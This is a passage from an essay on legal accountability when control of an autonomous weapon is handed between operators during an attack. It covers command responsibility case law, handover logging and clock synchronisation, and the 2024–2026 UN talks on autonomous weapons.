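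B's fault does not reduce anyone else's. Investigators who look only for whoever controlled the weapon at impact will always find B, and may overlook a commander who has allowed the same thing every week for a year.

Stumborg and colleagues describe decisions from an earlier phase as "inherited" by the next person. The word is useful but can mislead, because A and B answer for different things. A remains answerable for approving the attack on the evidence available at the time. B becomes answerable for letting it continue only once B could know about it and stop it.

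### If B could not have stopped it

Suppose instead that the bus arrives three seconds before impact. B has one second to notice it and cancel, but drivers in takeover studies needed almost three seconds just to respond. B is the named operator and knows about the attack but can't affect the outcome. It would be unfair to blame B for the deaths unless B had a real opportunity to refuse control, which a junior operator at a shift change may not have. If A had kept control, A would have had the same one second, so the handover may have made no difference, and the deaths may be an accident that neither operator could have prevented.

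Suppose the bus arrives at the moment of transfer, as before, but nobody has told B about the attack. B sees a bus pull up beside a truck and has no reason to act. If A was supposed to brief B, A answers for the omission. If there was no briefing procedure, the commander answers for it. If the station does not show permissions given at another station, the designer is also responsible. B is at fault only if B failed to ask something that a competent operator would have asked.

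Allies can guard against this mistake by cancelling every permission that the receiving side has not approved, and the same rule would work between A and B. The rule can't help once a weapon is diving at its target, which is another reason to delay the handover until after the strike.

In the last variation, the link fails just after A releases control and before B's station connects. The roster may list B as the operator, but neither A nor B can cancel the attack. A sensible rule would keep A accountable until the weapon has confirmed that it accepts B's commands. Someone would then be named as accountable throughout the transfer, but the rule would not protect the people on the bus. A and the commander can answer only for what they decided earlier, including whether to let the weapon finish an attack without a link.

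### The commander's liability

The commander did not approve the truck or touch the controls. Under international criminal law, however, a commander can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates commit. This is called command responsibility, and it has three main elements:

- The commander was the perpetrators' superior and had effective control over them.
- The commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit crimes or had done so.
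- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains its own version of command responsibility. A military commander may be guilty if they "should have known" about their forces' crimes, but the crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

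A transfer can make it unclear who is whose superior. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, so a commander's title alone does not establish it. If A and B belong to different units, A's commander can discipline A for a reckless approval but may be unable to make B cancel, while B's commander can order B to cancel but may be unable to punish A.

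A change of commander can cause a similar problem. Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army officer, took over a brigade on 1 April 1993, and prosecutors later charged him with failing to punish crimes that its members had allegedly committed that January. In 2003 the tribunal's appeals judges ruled, by three to two, that command responsibility does not cover crimes committed before the commander took over. But the previous commander, having left, may no longer have the power to punish anyone. In 2009 a trial chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone disagreed with the appeals judges' ruling. Without waiting for courts to agree, armed forces can order every incoming commander to report suspected crimes from before the change.

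Knowledge is also easy to lose in a transfer. If the outgoing commander does not mention two complaints about reckless approvals, the new commander will not know about them. Under the "should have known" standard, a court can still ask why the new commander made no enquiries. But the knowledge has to concern crimes, and knowing that the software sometimes mistakes buses for trucks does not amount to knowing that an operator is about to commit a crime.

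Hardly any commander could prevent a strike in ten seconds, but commanders have plenty of time to investigate afterwards. Even then, a commander's distance from the troops can be a defence for failing to act. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops abroad. A commander whose crew is flying under an ally's direction could make a similar argument.

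The biggest obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime before any of these elements matter. A weapon can't commit a crime, and B didn't commit one in the version with one second to react. If A's approval was also lawful, command responsibility does not apply, however careless the commander was about handovers. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the commander was directly guilty, for example of ordering an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive harm to civilians.

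### Is there a gap in the law?

Some governments think existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia's position that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. People still decide which weapon to use, where, and against what, and they already answer for those decisions. The law has never required a guilty person for every civilian death in war. A government can compensate the victims of its soldiers' honest mistakes and punish carelessness under its own military law. US military law, for instance, makes neglect of duty an offence even when it is unintentional.

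The most serious war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a transfer can divide one bad decision among several people who each have a defence. Suppose operator A approved a legitimate target, operator B took over with no time to check it, the commander followed the schedule, and the weapon destroyed a bus. Military law could punish carelessness, but only if somebody breached a clear duty, and there may be no rule about what A must tell B.

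Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued at the UN talks in Geneva that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. But people in full control of a weapon can also escape prosecution. On 3 October 2015, a crewed US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off early, without a normal briefing or the list of sites they must not attack. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

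The campaigners say only that control is necessary for accountability, so this doesn't refute them. But it suggests that keeping a person at the controls won't close the gap by itself, and doing so may even produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. B, whose name is in the log at the moment of impact, is an obvious candidate.

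Existing law can deal with an operator who knowingly attacks civilians or a commander who covers it up, but it deals badly with a handover in which several people are each slightly at fault. It would be better to attach duties to the transfer and enforce them under military law. The outgoing operator would have to disclose every active permission, the incoming operator would have to review the list before accepting, and the commander would have to forbid handovers during an attack except in an emergency. Prosecutors could prove a breach of these duties without showing that anyone intended to kill civilians, provided that someone kept a good record. Making it easier to convict people of war crimes would be a poor remedy, because the easiest person to convict would often be the incoming operator.

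### What the log has to record

Stumborg and colleagues list what an autonomous system's log might contain, including the identities of the accountable operators and commanders, every command received, every decision by a person or the machine, the software versions in use and each loss of signal. They also ask whether anyone documents transfers, and whether the logs will outlast the time limit for prosecuting a possible crime. They concede that logging may be impossible on disposable systems. A weapon that destroys itself in an attack usually destroys its log too, so the control stations need to save whatever it transmits.

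For a dispute about a handover, investigators would need at least these records:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Who had control? | Which station the weapon was obeying at each moment, according to the weapon |
| Who had engagement authority? | The holder's name, and when each permission began and expired |
| When did control pass? | Separate times for A's offer, B's acceptance and the weapon's confirmation |
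| What did A disclose? | The permissions and warnings as they appeared on B's screen, and B's response to each |
| Could anyone still cancel? | When the link worked, and the last moment at which the weapon would accept a cancellation |
| What happened first? | The measured difference between the clocks, with its margin of error |

Control and engagement authority need separate log entries because different people may hold them. The offer and the confirmation of a transfer also need separate times. If operator A's station records the end of A's control when A offers it, and operator B's station records the start of B's control when the weapon confirms it, the logs will show a gap even though A could have cancelled the transfer throughout that time.

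The log fields that Stumborg and colleagues list include time stamps but no comparison of clocks. Suppose B's station shows that B cancelled at 14:00:56, and the weapon's data shows that it accepted cancellations until 14:00:58. B appears to have acted in time, and the weapon appears to have malfunctioned. But if B's clock was three seconds slow, B cancelled at 14:00:59, one second too late. If each clock could be wrong by up to three seconds, nobody can be sure of the order of two events recorded less than six seconds apart.

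The equipment can measure the difference between the two clocks during the handover. Suppose B's station sends a message when its clock reads 50.00 seconds. The weapon replies immediately with the time on its own clock, 53.25, and the reply arrives when the station's clock reads 50.50. If the message and the reply took equally long, the message reached the weapon at 50.25 by the station's clock, so the weapon's clock is three seconds ahead. If they didn't, the estimate may be off by up to a quarter of a second, which is still accurate enough to settle an argument about two seconds.

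When control passes between allies, each may have a reason to alter its own log, so they should exchange copies at the handover, before either knows whether there will be a dispute. Even a perfect log can't show that the receiving ally understood a permission, only that it ticked the box beside it.

### Human control and responsibility in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

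The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. Among other measures, states should use them under a responsible chain of command and control, limit their targets, duration and area, and ensure that people can deactivate them in time or that they can disable themselves. States and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about the weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must also ensure individual accountability and have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the laws of war.

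The draft has no clause on passing control from one operator to another. It uses the word "transfer" only for supplying weapons and for the rule about machines. The phrase "at all times" comes closest to providing continuous accountability, but it applies to people's decisions, and an operator who never heard about an attack made no decision about it. The responsible chain of command helps only partly, because it links senior to junior ranks, while a handover is often between two operators of the same rank or two countries' forces.

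According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session. States agreed less on the wording. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records an earlier US objection that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of the laws of war.

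At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, delegates argued about whether the weapons should be "traceable", which could be read as requiring handover logs. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records Britain's objection that the term generally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Britain preferred to refer only to explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped both traceability and explainability, along with predictability, reliability and ethical considerations, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

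The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. It keeps the requirement for human control and judgement. The group's chair told the preparatory meeting that it also includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a provision on transfers between operators.

Governments already disagree about what they accepted. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, Türkiye said it understood that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The chair said the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon to cover one that chooses its own targets within a category. His explanation suggests that the definition may exclude a weapon sent against a particular formation that its users have identified. If so, the strike on the truck might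 fall outside the text, because A had chosen the target.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had argued in August that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, called the result a missed opportunity.

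The experts could use the two years to add a sentence requiring that an operator who takes control of an autonomous weapon first receive a list of its active permissions to attack, and that both sides keep a record of the handover. States that oppose a binding treaty could accept this more easily than a general standard of human control, because it would not restrict which weapons they may build.
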